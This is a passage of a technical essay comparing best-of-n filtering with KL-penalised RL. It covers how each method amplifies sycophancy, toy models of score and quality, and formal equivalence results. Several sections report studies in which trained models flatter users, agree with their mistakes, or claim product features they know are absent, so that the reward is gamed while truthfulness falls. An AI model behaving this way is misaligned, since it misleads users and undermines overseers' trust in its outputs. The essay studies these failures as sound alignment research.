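- **Feedback sycophancy**: the model praises an argument more when the user claims to like it.

| Form | Best-of-n, Claude 2's reward model | RL, Claude 2's reward model | RL, the other reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
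| Answer | fell | no rise reported | rose |
| Mimicry | fell | rose | no clear trend |
| Feedback | no fall reported | rose | rose |

In the mimicry row, the same reward model reduced the fault under filtering and increased it under training. This is consistent with davidad's view, but the two runs started from different models and used different prompts, and nobody matched their average proxy scores. Best-of-32 filtering also moves the outputs by only about 2.5 nats. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the effect depends on details of the optimisation method, and left the interaction between method and reward model to later work.

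They also tried adding an exchange to each conversation before scoring it with the reward model. In this exchange, the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees to give them. Best-of-n with this change consistently returned less sycophantic replies than best-of-n without it. So even where filtering with the ordinary reward model reduced sycophancy, it left some that better scoring would have removed.

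### What each method amplifies

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimisation makes a feature more common. Let $g$ be 1 if an output has the feature, say flattery, and 0 if it doesn't. Let $t = 1/\beta$, so that a weaker KL penalty means a larger $t$. The ideal result of training with a KL penalty multiplies each output's base probability by $e^{tr}$ and rescales the total to one. With all averages on the right taken over the base model's outputs, the change in the feature's frequency is

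$$\mathbb{E}_t[g] - \mathbb{E}[g] \;=\; \frac{\mathbb{E}[g\,e^{tr}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{tr}]} - \mathbb{E}[g] \;=\; \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(g,\, e^{tr})}{\mathbb{E}[e^{tr}]}$$

When optimisation is weak, $e^{tr}$ is close to $1 + tr$, and the change is approximately

$$t\,\mathrm{Cov}(g, r) \;=\; t\,p(1-p)\,(\bar r_1 - \bar r_0)$$

where $p$ is the feature's frequency in the base model, and $\bar r_1$ and $\bar r_0$ are the average scores of outputs with and without it. Suppose 20% of outputs flatter and they score one point higher on average. At $t = 0.1$, flattery rises by about $0.1 \times 0.16$, or 1.6 percentage points. The factor $p(1-p)$ means that a model which almost never flatters, or almost always does, changes little at first.

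For best-of-n, let $U$ be an output's score quantile, the rank from 0 to 1 used earlier. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of an output at rank $U$ by $nU^{n-1}$, which averages to 1, so

$$\mathbb{E}_n[g] - \mathbb{E}[g] \;=\; \mathbb{E}[g\,nU^{n-1}] - \mathbb{E}[g] \;=\; \mathrm{Cov}(g,\, nU^{n-1})$$

This is exact as long as scores don't tie. For best-of-2 it is $2\,\mathrm{Cov}(g, U)$, which has the same form as the weak-training result but with ranks in place of scores. Both methods amplify whatever the base model's top-scored outputs have more of than its other outputs, and neither formula includes a term for what raters meant to reward.

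The formulas also help explain Sharma and colleagues' mixed results. Mimicry fell under best-of-n because the scorer tended to rank drafts that repeated the user's mistake below the model's other drafts. With another model's drafts, the same scorer could increase mimicry.

### Flattery among the top-scored drafts

Suppose that 20% of a model's drafts flatter the user. All of them score in the top half, where they make up 40% of the drafts at every rank. Best-of-n returns a draft from the top half unless all n draws fall in the bottom half, which has probability $0.5^n$. The chance that the user sees flattery is therefore

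$$0.4\,(1 - 0.5^n)$$

This is 20% for a single draw, 37.5% for n = 4 and almost 40% for n = 16. It can't exceed 40%, because within the top half a higher rank doesn't make flattery any more likely. Other arrangements of the same 20% give very different results:

| Draws | 40% of drafts throughout the top half | Every draft in the top fifth | Half the drafts from the 50th to the 90th percentile, none above |
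|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 59% | 30% |
| 16 | 40% | 97% | 9% |
| 64 | 40% | 100% | under 0.1% |

In the last column, raters like flattery but like the best honest answers more. Choosing the highest-rated of a few draws makes flattery more common, but choosing from many draws almost eliminates it. A developer who tested only best-of-4 would wrongly conclude that best-of-64 also increases flattery.

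Training depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. If every draft in the top half had one score and every draft in the bottom half another, ideal training with a KL penalty would also approach 40% flattery in the first case. With uneven scores, the two methods can give different results. Shapira and colleagues give an example in which every agreeing answer scores 1, while corrections usually score 0 but occasionally score much higher. Suppose half the drafts agree, and one correction in twenty scores 10. Best-of-4 then returns an agreeing answer 85% of the time, while ideal training to the same average score, about 1.8, does so only 49% of the time. Best-of-4 seldom returns an answer that scores 0, and usually returns an agreeing one instead. Training reaches the same average by making the rare 10s more common, and leaves many of the 0s in place.

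If the flattering answers occasionally get a 10 instead, the comparison reverses, with 15% flattery under best-of-4 and 51% under training. A biased rating therefore doesn't by itself favour either method.

### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favor replies that agree with a mistaken user. They used questions that included the user's wrong answer or an unjustified challenge. For each question, they generated 64 replies with instructions to agree with the user and 64 with instructions to correct the user, then scored them all with three public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. Some of this preference could be for an encouraging style, because the instructions may also have changed the replies' tone or length, which the study didn't control for.

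Shapira and colleagues then ran best-of-n on a different model. Sycophancy rose with the number of draws on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and fell on the others. This is good evidence for the covariance account of filtering, particularly since the tilt in scores was measured on one set of replies and predicted sycophancy in another. The evidence on training is weaker. A publicly available PPO version of the model was more sycophantic than the version before PPO, but its training hadn't used the scores they filtered with.

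Bhattacharjee and colleagues come closer to a controlled test of training, although they used a language model as the judge instead of human raters. For 20 values, such as supportiveness, they wrote pairs of grading instructions, one emphasising the value and the other its opposite, and trained a small Llama model on each. The supportive instructions tended to reward agreement without mentioning sycophancy. After 10 training steps, inappropriate agreement was 0.3 percentage points more common with instructions that emphasised the values than with those that emphasised their opposites. The gap grew to 1.1 points after 250 steps and 3.0 after 1,000. They had chosen values that seemed likely to produce this effect, and when they used 20 random values instead, the gaps went in both directions.

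A reward model's tilt towards agreement depends on more than how often raters prefer agreeing answers. Shapira and colleagues proved that, if the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters, the average score gap between agreeing answers and corrections equals the average log-odds of an agreeing answer beating a correction. Suppose four-fifths of agreeing answers each win 65% of these comparisons, while the rest are absurdly servile and win 5%. Agreeing answers then win 53% of comparisons overall, but their average score is about 0.09 points lower than that of corrections, because log-odds give lopsided losses more weight. Weak training would reduce agreement slightly, but harder optimisation could increase it, since most agreeing answers still score above the corrections.

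They also conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, since that person may hold the misconception. The large gap for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, where users judge answers to their own prompts, is consistent with this. But the three datasets differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to test the conjecture.

### What filtering cannot repair

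Drawing more outputs doesn't help if the scorer ranks them wrongly. Sharma and colleagues showed this with the model they had told to agree with users' misconceptions. They drew 4,096 replies per misconception and filtered the same replies with different scorers. On the hardest misconceptions, an ideal scorer that always ranked truthful replies first still returned a sycophantic one about 25% of the time, presumably because none of the replies was truthful. Claude 2's reward model returned a sycophantic reply about 75% of the time. So on around half of these misconceptions, it ranked a sycophantic reply first even though a truthful one was available.

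The problem extends beyond flattery. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) tested best-of-32 on five benchmarks with checkable answers, in subjects such as mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. It used 14 scorers, one of which scored only by length, and every question had both right and wrong answers among the 32. It compared the scorers with a rule that ignores content and always returns the answer in the same position, such as the seventh, using whichever position turned out best in hindsight. The scorers did worse than this rule in 30 of 70 tests. Hindsight gives the rule an advantage, but with about 500 questions per test, luck should put the best position no more than about five points above a random pick. In those 30 tests, filtering therefore gained very little over picking an answer at random, and may have done worse.

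Filtering can only select from drafts that the base model produces, so it can't teach the model to invent more convincing evidence, as training seems to have done in Wen and colleagues' experiment. But if the base model already produces some convincing falsehoods and raters score them highly, filtering will select them.

The remedy for a biased score is to change the score, and the same change can help both methods. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount from the score of any answer that agrees with a user who is wrong. For ideal training with a KL penalty, they derived the smallest deduction that stops agreement from rising above its level in the base model:

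$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{t}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{tr}$ over the base model's agreeing and correcting answers. The paper doesn't test this deduction, but it cites earlier work in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-n. This method needs a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult when an answer endorses a claim only by what it leaves out. It also needs someone to establish that the user is wrong, and raters who share the user's misconception can't do that.

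## How training can raise a rated feature without the intended one

Correcting a biased score helps both methods, but davidad's third premise describes a problem that can arise even when the score predicts quality well. Raising the score may not improve quality, just as pushing a barometer's needle down won't make it rain, even though a falling needle predicts rain. Among the base model's outputs, those with high scores tend to have certain other qualities, so a filter that selects for the score gets those qualities too. Training changes whatever in the model produces high scores, and the other qualities improve only if they depend on something this changes.

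### Two correlated quantities

Erik Jenner gave an example in the thread under Buck's post. Suppose every output has a score $X$ and a quality $Y$. Both follow bell curves with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is, say, 0.5. The highest-scoring of 1,000 draws has an average score of about 3.24. Since the expected quality at score $x$ is $0.5x$, that draw's quality averages 1.62. A developer could instead change the distribution so that a single draw typically scores 3.24. If the change only adds 3.24 to every score, the average quality stays at 0.

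Among the shifted model's outputs, the correlation between score and quality is still 0.5, so higher-scoring outputs still tend to be better. But a score of 3.24 used to correspond to a quality of 1.62, and now it corresponds to a quality of 0. A rater who learned what high scores mean from the base model's outputs will overestimate the quality of the new model's outputs.

A KL penalty discourages this kind of change. Shifting the average score by $a$ and the average quality by $b$, with correlation $\rho$, costs

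$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{a^2 - 2\rho ab + b^2}{2(1-\rho^2)}$$

For a given $a$, this is smallest when $b = \rho a$, which is the change in quality that the original correlation predicts.

| Change | Average score | Average quality | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000 draws | 3.24 | 1.62 | 5.9 nats |
| Shift the score only | 3.24 | 0 | 7.0 nats |
| Shift both along the regression line | 3.24 | 1.62 | 5.25 nats |

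Best-of-1,000 has a larger penalty than the shift in the last row because it also narrows the spread of scores. The penalty for shifting the score alone is a third larger than for shifting both score and quality, so a model that minimised the penalty would keep the correlation between them. In general, shifting the score alone multiplies the penalty by $1/(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation. That makes it more than five times as large at a correlation of 0.9, but only 4% larger at 0.2. When a visible feature is a poor sign of quality, the penalty therefore does little to preserve what connection there is.

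### What is easier to change

Jenner was unsure what kinds of changes RLHF makes in practice. An extension of the example shows why that matters. Suppose the score depends equally on understanding $U$ and style $S$, while quality depends equally on understanding and on some other factor $R$ that raters can't see:

$$X = \frac{U + S}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad Y = \frac{U + R}{\sqrt 2}$$

If the three factors are independent and vary equally, the correlation between $X$ and $Y$ is again 0.5. If training then shifts the average of each factor in proportion to its effect on the score, understanding and style rise by the same amount, because they affect the score equally, and $R$ doesn't change. Quality therefore rises half as much as the score. When the average score reaches 3.24, the average quality is 1.62, the same as under filtering, even without a KL penalty.

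Real training may not change style and understanding equally. If style responds ten times as readily as understanding, quality is only 0.29 when the score reaches 3.24. If understanding responds ten times as readily as style, quality is 2.95 at the same score, much better than filtering achieves. Style probably responds more readily when it is a matter of tone, because a model can change its tone without learning anything about the subject. This seems less likely when an answer has to be correct to be convincing, as with a program that has to run.

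### A model with three parts

The toy model that Sam Marks built with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas treats a language model as a mixture of three parts. Part A tries to be both true and persuasive, part B only true, and part C only persuasive. On each draw, the parts produce independent, normally distributed values $a$, $b$ and $c$, with averages $\mu_A$, $\mu_B$ and $\mu_C$ and standard deviations $\sigma_A$, $\sigma_B$ and $\sigma_C$. The weights $w_A$, $w_B$ and $w_C$ are never negative and sum to one. The output's truth $T$ and persuasiveness $P$ are

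$$T = w_A a + w_B b, \qquad P = w_A a + w_C c$$

Raters can measure only persuasiveness. The two quantities share the term $w_A a$, so their covariance is $w_A^2\sigma_A^2$, and the average truth of outputs with persuasiveness $p$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[T \mid P = p] = w_A\mu_A + w_B\mu_B + \frac{p - w_A\mu_A - w_C\mu_C}{1 + \left(\dfrac{w_C\,\sigma_C}{w_A\,\sigma_A}\right)^2}$$

Truth rises linearly with persuasiveness, so a stricter filter always returns truer outputs. In this model, RL changes only the weights on the three parts. Without a KL penalty, it puts all the weight on A or C, whichever is more persuasive on average.

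If the parts have equal weights and standard deviations of 1, with $\mu_A = \mu_B = 1$ and $\mu_C = 2$, the base model averages 0.67 for truth and 1 for persuasiveness. Filtered outputs with a persuasiveness of 2 have an average truth of $0.67 + 0.5 \times (2-1)$, or 1.17. RL puts all the weight on part C, which also gives an average persuasiveness of 2 but an average truth of 0. If the values of $\mu_A$ and $\mu_C$ are swapped, RL puts all the weight on part A, and the average truth is 2 with RL and 1.5 with filtering.

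| More persuasive part | Truth in the base model | Truth after filtering | Truth after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, which ignores truth | 0.67 | 1.17 | 0 |
| A, which is also true | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.00 |

Filtering is practical here, since about one draw in 59 reaches a persuasiveness of 2. A developer who wanted only the average to be 2 could set the threshold near 1.81, which about one draw in 23 would pass. But the number of draws needed rises steeply with the target. With $\mu_C = 4$, RL would reach an average persuasiveness of 4, a level that only about one base-model draw in 2.7 million reaches. Marks saw this as an example of how filtering can be uncompetitive if people do want persuasiveness.

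In the thread, Marks and others raised serious objections to the model. Paul Christiano pointed out that it is too rigid to learn the distribution that filtering produces, which is part of why filtering does better. Marks agreed that no weighting of three fixed parts could match either the filtered distribution or the ideal result of RL with a KL penalty, but doubted that real language models could represent that ideal result very well either.

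Marks and Christiano were both more worried about the fixed budget. Because the weights must sum to one, making the model more persuasive through part C takes weight away from the parts that produce truth. Christiano thought this assumption led directly to the conclusion that fine-tuning always trades truth against persuasion while filtering can improve both. Suppose instead that each weight can rise to 1 independently. In the case where C is the more persuasive part, training would raise A and C to 1 and put no pressure on B, which would stay at one third. Truth would double from 0.67 to 1.33, and persuasiveness would reach 3. Filtering to that persuasiveness would give a higher truth, 1.67, but only about one draw in 90,000 would be that persuasive.

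Marks also doubted that the example explains the overoptimisation researchers have measured, because best-of-n suffers from overoptimisation too, and the example gives no reason to expect that. Marks found the example useful mainly for expressing the idea that RL strengthens capabilities according to how much they cause high rewards, while filtering uses only their correlation with high rewards.

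### Training also follows correlations

Even that idea needs qualifying, because an RL algorithm has no direct access to causes. It reinforces any feature that happened to accompany the high scores. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common algorithm for training reasoning models, draws a group of outputs for each prompt and compares their scores. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, worked out what this does to a feature that an output either has or lacks. If $n$ of $G$ outputs succeed, and $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures have the feature, then one update pushes the feature up or down in proportion to

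$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G - n}$$

Suppose 4 of 16 outputs succeed, and the model checked its work in 3 of the 4 successes and 3 of the 12 failures. Checking appears in 75% of the successes and 25% of the failures, so training makes it more common, whether or not it caused the successes. This example ignores the KL penalty and some details of the algorithm.

A filter that keeps only the successful outputs changes the feature's frequency by the same difference multiplied by the share of outputs that failed. In the example, checking rises from 6 in 16 outputs to 3 in 4. So a single round of training and a filter favour the same features, which agrees with the covariance formulas that Shapira and colleagues derived. If truthful answers are more common among those that raters like, the first round of RL should tend to favour truth, as a filter would.

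After that, training differs from filtering in two ways. First, a training update changes shared weights, so how far each feature moves depends on how easily the weights can change it. Second, each later round of training depends on the correlations in the current model's outputs. If the model has learned to make false answers as convincing as true ones, truth no longer predicts a high score, and further training no longer favours it. A filter always selects from the outputs of the unchanged base model, so the correlation it depends on stays the same.

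Filtering and training differ most clearly when the scores are random. A random filter does no harm, because it returns an ordinary sample from the model, but training on random scores can make the model much worse. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained models with random rewards in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. A fine-tuned OLMo 3 model trained on 100 mathematics prompts fell from 86% to about 32% accuracy on grade-school maths problems within 400 steps, though its general knowledge and instruction-following barely declined. With 10,000 varied prompts instead, performance collapsed on all three.

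But a Qwen model specialised in mathematics improved with random rewards on a narrow set of prompts. Clay and colleagues attribute both results to the model's existing tendencies. Its most likely answers come up most often, so they receive the most reward by chance, which helps if those answers are right. Training can therefore improve or worsen quality even when the score contains no information.

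### When the model knows but does not tell

The most direct evidence for the third premise comes from a simulated shop in *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). An assistant with information about the products helped customers who could see only the prices. The information showed that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, showed that it didn't, or left the feature out. The researchers compared a small Llama 3 model before and after RLHF aimed at users' immediate satisfaction.

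| The assistant's information | Claims the feature, before RLHF | Claims the feature, after RLHF | Best-of-8 before RLHF (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% | 100% |
| Not mentioned | 20.9% | 84.5% | 85% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% | 63% |

More than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating after training, but the association between the information the assistant had and its claims fell by about half, from 0.575 to 0.269 on a scale from 0 to 1. The three situations were equally common, so the figures imply that when the assistant said the product had the feature, it was right 73% of the time before training and 39% afterwards. It would have been right 33% of the time if it had always said so.

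Liang and colleagues also estimated what the model believed by asking it multiple-choice questions and measuring the probability it gave each answer. They found that training had weakened the link between these beliefs and the model's claims more than it had damaged the beliefs themselves. This fits Jenner's suggestion that the mechanisms for truth and for high ratings are partly separate.

The study didn't test filtering, but the last column of the table estimates its effect. The estimate assumes that the scorer always prefers a claim that the product has the feature, and that such a claim is equally likely in every scenario of a given type. Under these assumptions, best-of-8 sampling from the untrained model would mislead customers about as often as the trained model does, and its claims would be right only 40% of the time. The estimated rate of misleading customers would be too high if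 the untrained model made all its false claims in a few scenarios, because extra samples in the other scenarios would contain none.

This happens because best-of-n has to return an answer for every customer. A filter that could return nothing, passing a single draw only if it claimed the feature, would keep the original 73% accuracy. The correlation that davidad wanted to preserve holds partly across questions, since a model makes more confident claims where it has better information. Choosing the most confident answer to each question separately discards much of that correlation. This weakens both the fourth premise and the case against RL, because a filter can break a correlation without changing the model's weights.

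### What changes inside the model

Researchers can also look for separate mechanisms directly. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared pretrained models with the same models after some or all of post-training. To find where a model stores a fact, they ran it on a true statement and a false one, copied its internal state at one layer and word from the first run into the second, and checked whether this pushed the model towards answering "true". Repeating this for every layer and word gives a map of which positions affect the answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, the maps from before and after post-training correlated at about 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets.

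They also found that both versions represent truth in much the same way. Subtracting the average internal state for false statements from the average for true ones gives a direction that separates the two. This direction was very similar before and after training, and the researchers could use one version's direction to change the other's judgements. The corresponding direction for refusing harmful requests changed much more. Post-training therefore seems to leave a model's representation of truth largely intact while changing how it responds, which suggests how a model could keep its knowledge but stop reporting it. However, Du and colleagues used simple statements, such as which country a city is in, and their trained models had been through several kinds of post-training, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of RL.

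Research on sycophancy also suggests that post-training adjusts mechanisms that pretraining has already built. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) examined attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, and found that sycophancy and lying depend on some of the same ones. In a small Qwen model with no alignment training, 7 of the top 15 heads overlapped, about ten times as many as expected by chance. When Meta updated the post-training of its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model but kept the same pretrained weights, sycophancy fell roughly tenfold, while the share of overlapping heads barely changed. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) followed a related mechanism through successive stages of post-training and reached the same conclusion.

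These results support the idea that training changes how strongly a model uses existing mechanisms. That change can be for the better, as when the Llama update made the model much less sycophantic. But because the mechanism remains, a later round of training with a worse score might bring the behaviour back quickly, though neither study is direct evidence of that.

Measured sycophancy can also rise without any change in the model's tendency to defer. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) studies 13 pretrained and post-trained models and separates how far a user's claim moves a model from how firmly the model held its answer beforehand. It finds that post-training changes firmness far more than it changes the effect of the claim. Suppose a false claim always lowers the log-odds of the right answer by 2. A model that started at 3 keeps its answer, and one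 that started at 1 switches. A test that counts only switches would give the second model a higher sycophancy score, although the claim had the same effect on both.

### Old behaviour or new

If RL only makes existing behaviour more common, a filter with enough draws could find everything that training finds. Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k draws solves a problem. According to Clay and colleagues, Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that RL-trained models do better when k is small but that base models catch up as k grows. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) gives a reason to expect this when the KL penalty is strong, since a strong penalty mostly limits training to reweighting responses that the base model can already reach.

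Whether reinforcement learning produces the intended feature seems to depend on the reward. Clay and colleagues trained models to produce a particular film quotation, rewarding them only when it appeared in full. A model that produced it 3.5% of the time before training reached 99.9%, but one that started at 0.5% reached only 10%, and one that never produced it learned nothing. When the reward gave partial credit for text close to the quotation, the model that started at 0.5% produced the quotation nearly half the time.

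The effect was larger on a competition mathematics problem that a Qwen model solved in 3.9% of attempts. Training with a reward for the right final answer raised this to 10.2%. A reward that gave credit for each of five intermediate steps raised it to 92.2%, and the model combined partial steps into solutions that differed from the reference solution. The result comes from a single problem with a reward built for it, and even partial credit failed when the researchers had first trained the model to avoid the right answer. But it shows that graded rewards can lead a model to solutions it would otherwise rarely find.

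Abdulsalam and colleagues found that a model learned new procedures from a reward that checked only the format and the final answer. They trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings of letters by fixed rules, then used RL to teach it to reduce a string to a single letter. On the harder problems, writing out every step would have exceeded the model's output limit. The pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. After RL, the model solved such problems within 16 attempts by merging several steps into one. For example, if the rules turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", it could go straight from "bae" to "a".

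The shortcuts depended on habits from pretraining, so they weren't entirely new. When the pretraining data had the same overall share of reductions but fewer of them in a row, RL didn't reliably produce the shortcuts. A larger model, Qwen3-4B, gave similar results when simplifying logic circuits. Nine test circuits called for a shortcut that the training problems had never required, and after RL the model applied it correctly on 7 of them.

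In the string experiment, RL also improved something the reward didn't measure. The checker didn't test whether the intermediate steps followed the rules, so a model could in principle reach the right letter through invalid steps. But these stayed rare during RL, and valid shortcuts made up a growing share of the other steps. Training discouraged invalid steps because they were more common in failed attempts. This is the favourable case in Marks's model, where the part that earns the reward also has the intended quality.

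Human approval may work differently, because an invalid step that sounds convincing can raise the score. A learned reward model also gives every answer a graded score, so it can guide training towards rare outputs, much as partial credit did in the mathematics experiment. If it gives some credit for each persuasive feature, training could produce a style of argument that the base model almost never uses and that would not turn up when filtering a practical number of its outputs. None of these experiments on new behaviour used human approval as the reward, so it is uncertain how often this happens.

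## Why training with a KL penalty can match filtering

Buck replied to davidad that RL with a KL penalty ideally produces a reweighted copy of the base model. Best-of-n also produces a reweighted copy. Training can therefore do more damage than filtering only if the two methods weight scores differently or if real training falls short of its ideal result.

### The best result training could reach

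Shapira and colleagues' covariance formulas started from this best result. For a single prompt, it is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$. Putting this into the training objective turns it into

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}) \;=\; \beta\log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

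The term $\beta\log Z$ doesn't depend on the trained model $\pi$. The last divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum.

At this optimum, a one-point lead in score multiplies an output's relative probability by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 for β = 1 and 7.4 for β = 0.5. The training column in the example about the Earth's orbit shows such an optimum. Its five updates each multiply relative probability by 1.2 per point, for a total factor of 2.49, which corresponds to a β of about 1.10.

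As β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the highest-scoring output. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this "distribution collapse" in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, and point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward. Without the penalty, a model trained to write good poems would, at its optimum, write the single best poem every time and lose the spread of answers that shows how uncertain it is.

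Korbak and colleagues interpret the optimum under the KL penalty as a Bayesian update, in which the base model is the prior, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. Suppose β is 1 and $e^{r}$ is the probability that a reply is inoffensive. The base model writes a blunt reply 90% of the time and a tactful one 10% of the time. The blunt reply has a 0.2 probability of being inoffensive, and the tactful one has a 0.8 probability. By Bayes' rule, $\pi^*$ should write the tactful reply 0.08/(0.18 + 0.08), or about 31%, of the time.

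A filter can produce the same result. If it keeps each draft with probability $e^{r}$ and otherwise draws again, it returns the tactful reply 31% of the time. This method works for any score with a known maximum, although it may need many draws. Korbak and colleagues treat RL and filtering as two ways of approximating a target distribution, and they separate the choice of target from the quality of the approximation. A biased score gives both methods a bad target, so any extra damage from RL must come from a different target or a worse approximation.

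### Best-of-n as a reweighting by rank

Let $F(r)$ be the rank used earlier, the share of the base model's outputs that score below $r$. An output wins only if the other n − 1 draws all score lower, so without ties the density of best-of-n is

$$\pi_n(y) = n\,F(r(y))^{\,n-1}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y) = n\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{(n-1)\log F(r(y))}$$

This is the KL-penalised optimum with $\log F(r)$ as the reward and β = 1/(n − 1). If a developer replaced every score with the logarithm of its rank and then trained perfectly with β = 1/3, a single draw from the trained model would have the same distribution as best-of-4.

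So the effect of ideal training on an output depends on the size of its score, while best-of-n uses only the score's rank. The table shows how much each method multiplies an output's probability if scores follow a bell curve and both methods raise the average score 1.77 standard deviations above the base model's.

| Output's score (standard deviations from average) | Best-of-16 | Ideal training |
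|---|---|---|
| −1 | almost 0 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0.0005 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 11 | 7 |
| 3 | 15.7 | 42 |
| 4 | 16.0 | 246 |

Best-of-16 almost eliminates mediocre outputs, but it can't make any output more than 16 times as likely. Training keeps more of the mediocre outputs but has no such limit on how much more likely it can make the best ones.

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) places both methods in one class. Methods in this class multiply each output's probability under the base model by a function that never decreases as the output's score rises. Two outputs with equal scores get equal multipliers, so their relative probabilities don't change. The average quality of outputs at any given score therefore stays the same as in the base model, which matters for davidad's argument.

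In Erik Jenner's example, base-model outputs that scored 3.24 had an average quality of 1.62, but a badly chosen change to the weights reduced that quality to 0. Ideal training with a KL penalty can't cause this drop, because it raises the average score by 1/β and the average quality by 0.5/β. When the average score reaches 3.24, the average quality is 1.62, the same as under filtering. The third premise is therefore false under these ideal conditions. Either method can still lower quality if the highest-scoring outputs tend to be worse, but in that case the correlation had already failed among the base model's own outputs.

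### Which weighting is better?

Gui and colleagues compared weightings by their win rate, the chance that an output scores higher than a fresh draw from the base model. They prefer this to the average score because comparisons show which of two outputs is better but do not determine a unique scale for the scores. They proved that the highest win rate for a given KL divergence comes from multiplying each base probability by $e^{cF(r)}$, where the constant $c$ sets the strength of the weighting. This is also the optimum of KL-penalised training when the reward is the rank, $F(r)$.

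Best-of-n comes very close to this. If someone draws n outputs and then one more, each of the n + 1 is equally likely to be the best, so the best of the first n beats the extra one with probability n/(n + 1). The last column below comes from their formula for the optimum.

| n | KL divergence | Win rate of best-of-n | Highest possible win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 nats | 66.7% | 67.6% |
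| 4 | 0.64 nats | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| 16 | 1.84 nats | 94.12% | 94.13% |

If the goal is the highest average score for a given divergence, the best choice is the exponential weighting that ideal training produces, so filtering isn't better in general. The score also determines which response wins, so the theorem guarantees nothing about truth or usefulness if the score is wrong. The theorem does support filtering as a way to limit side effects, to the extent that KL divergence measures them. On a dialogue task, Gui and colleagues found that best-of-8 won often while barely changing the length of responses. The other training methods they tried had to change length more to win as often.

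### When the two methods give the same outputs

Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, worked out when best-of-n and the KL-penalised optimum coincide. If no two outputs tie, this happens exactly when the scores have a maximum and the amount by which outputs fall short of it follows an exponential distribution with mean β(n − 1). When that mean is one point, for example, best-of-5 matches ideal training with β = 1/4. There is no reason to expect real scores to follow this distribution exactly, so the two methods will usually differ somewhat.

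The difference may matter less for long outputs. In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) considered outputs of $m$ tokens and allowed training a divergence of $\delta$ nats per token, or $m\delta$ in total. They compared the optimal trained distribution with best-of-n for $n = e^{m\delta}$ and showed that the divergence between the two, divided by $m$, goes to zero as $m$ grows.

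The proof needs two strong assumptions, that the model draws each token independently of the others and that the score is a sum of bounded contributions from single tokens. One odd phrase then can't produce an enormous score. An extremely high score needs many favourable tokens at once, which is exponentially rare. The number of draws is also impractical, since at a divergence of 0.1 nats per token, an output of 300 tokens would need $e^{30}$ draws, or about ten trillion. A per-token divergence that shrinks to zero can still add up to a large total over a long output.

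Yang and colleagues also ran small numerical tests. With randomly generated models and scores over more than 1,000 possible outputs, the divergence between the two methods never exceeded 0.01 nats for any n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten possible outputs, it stayed below 0.5 nats. So the methods can also be close at practical values of n, at least when the scores aren't related to the model's probabilities in an unusual way.

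Balasundaram and Rameshwar dropped the assumption that tokens are independent and found the same limit. They let each token depend on a fixed number of earlier ones, and their score is a sum of local terms, such as a penalty for repeating a word. The theorem doesn't cover a reward model that scores whether a conclusion follows from an argument three paragraphs earlier, because that score isn't a sum of local terms.

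Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, gives a bound for finite n that requires only that scores lie between some −M and M. The bound doesn't show that the two methods converge, because it gets looser with more draws. One factor shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, but another, $e^{2M/\beta} - 1$, grows at least as fast as n − 1 because matching a larger n requires a smaller β.

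### One sentence with an enormous score

In the thread, LawrenceC agreed with Buck's reply, provided the score contains no huge upward errors. LawrenceC imagined a base model that produces a million ordinary sentences and one adversarial sentence, all equally often. The ordinary sentences have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the adversarial sentence scores 100,000 by mistake.

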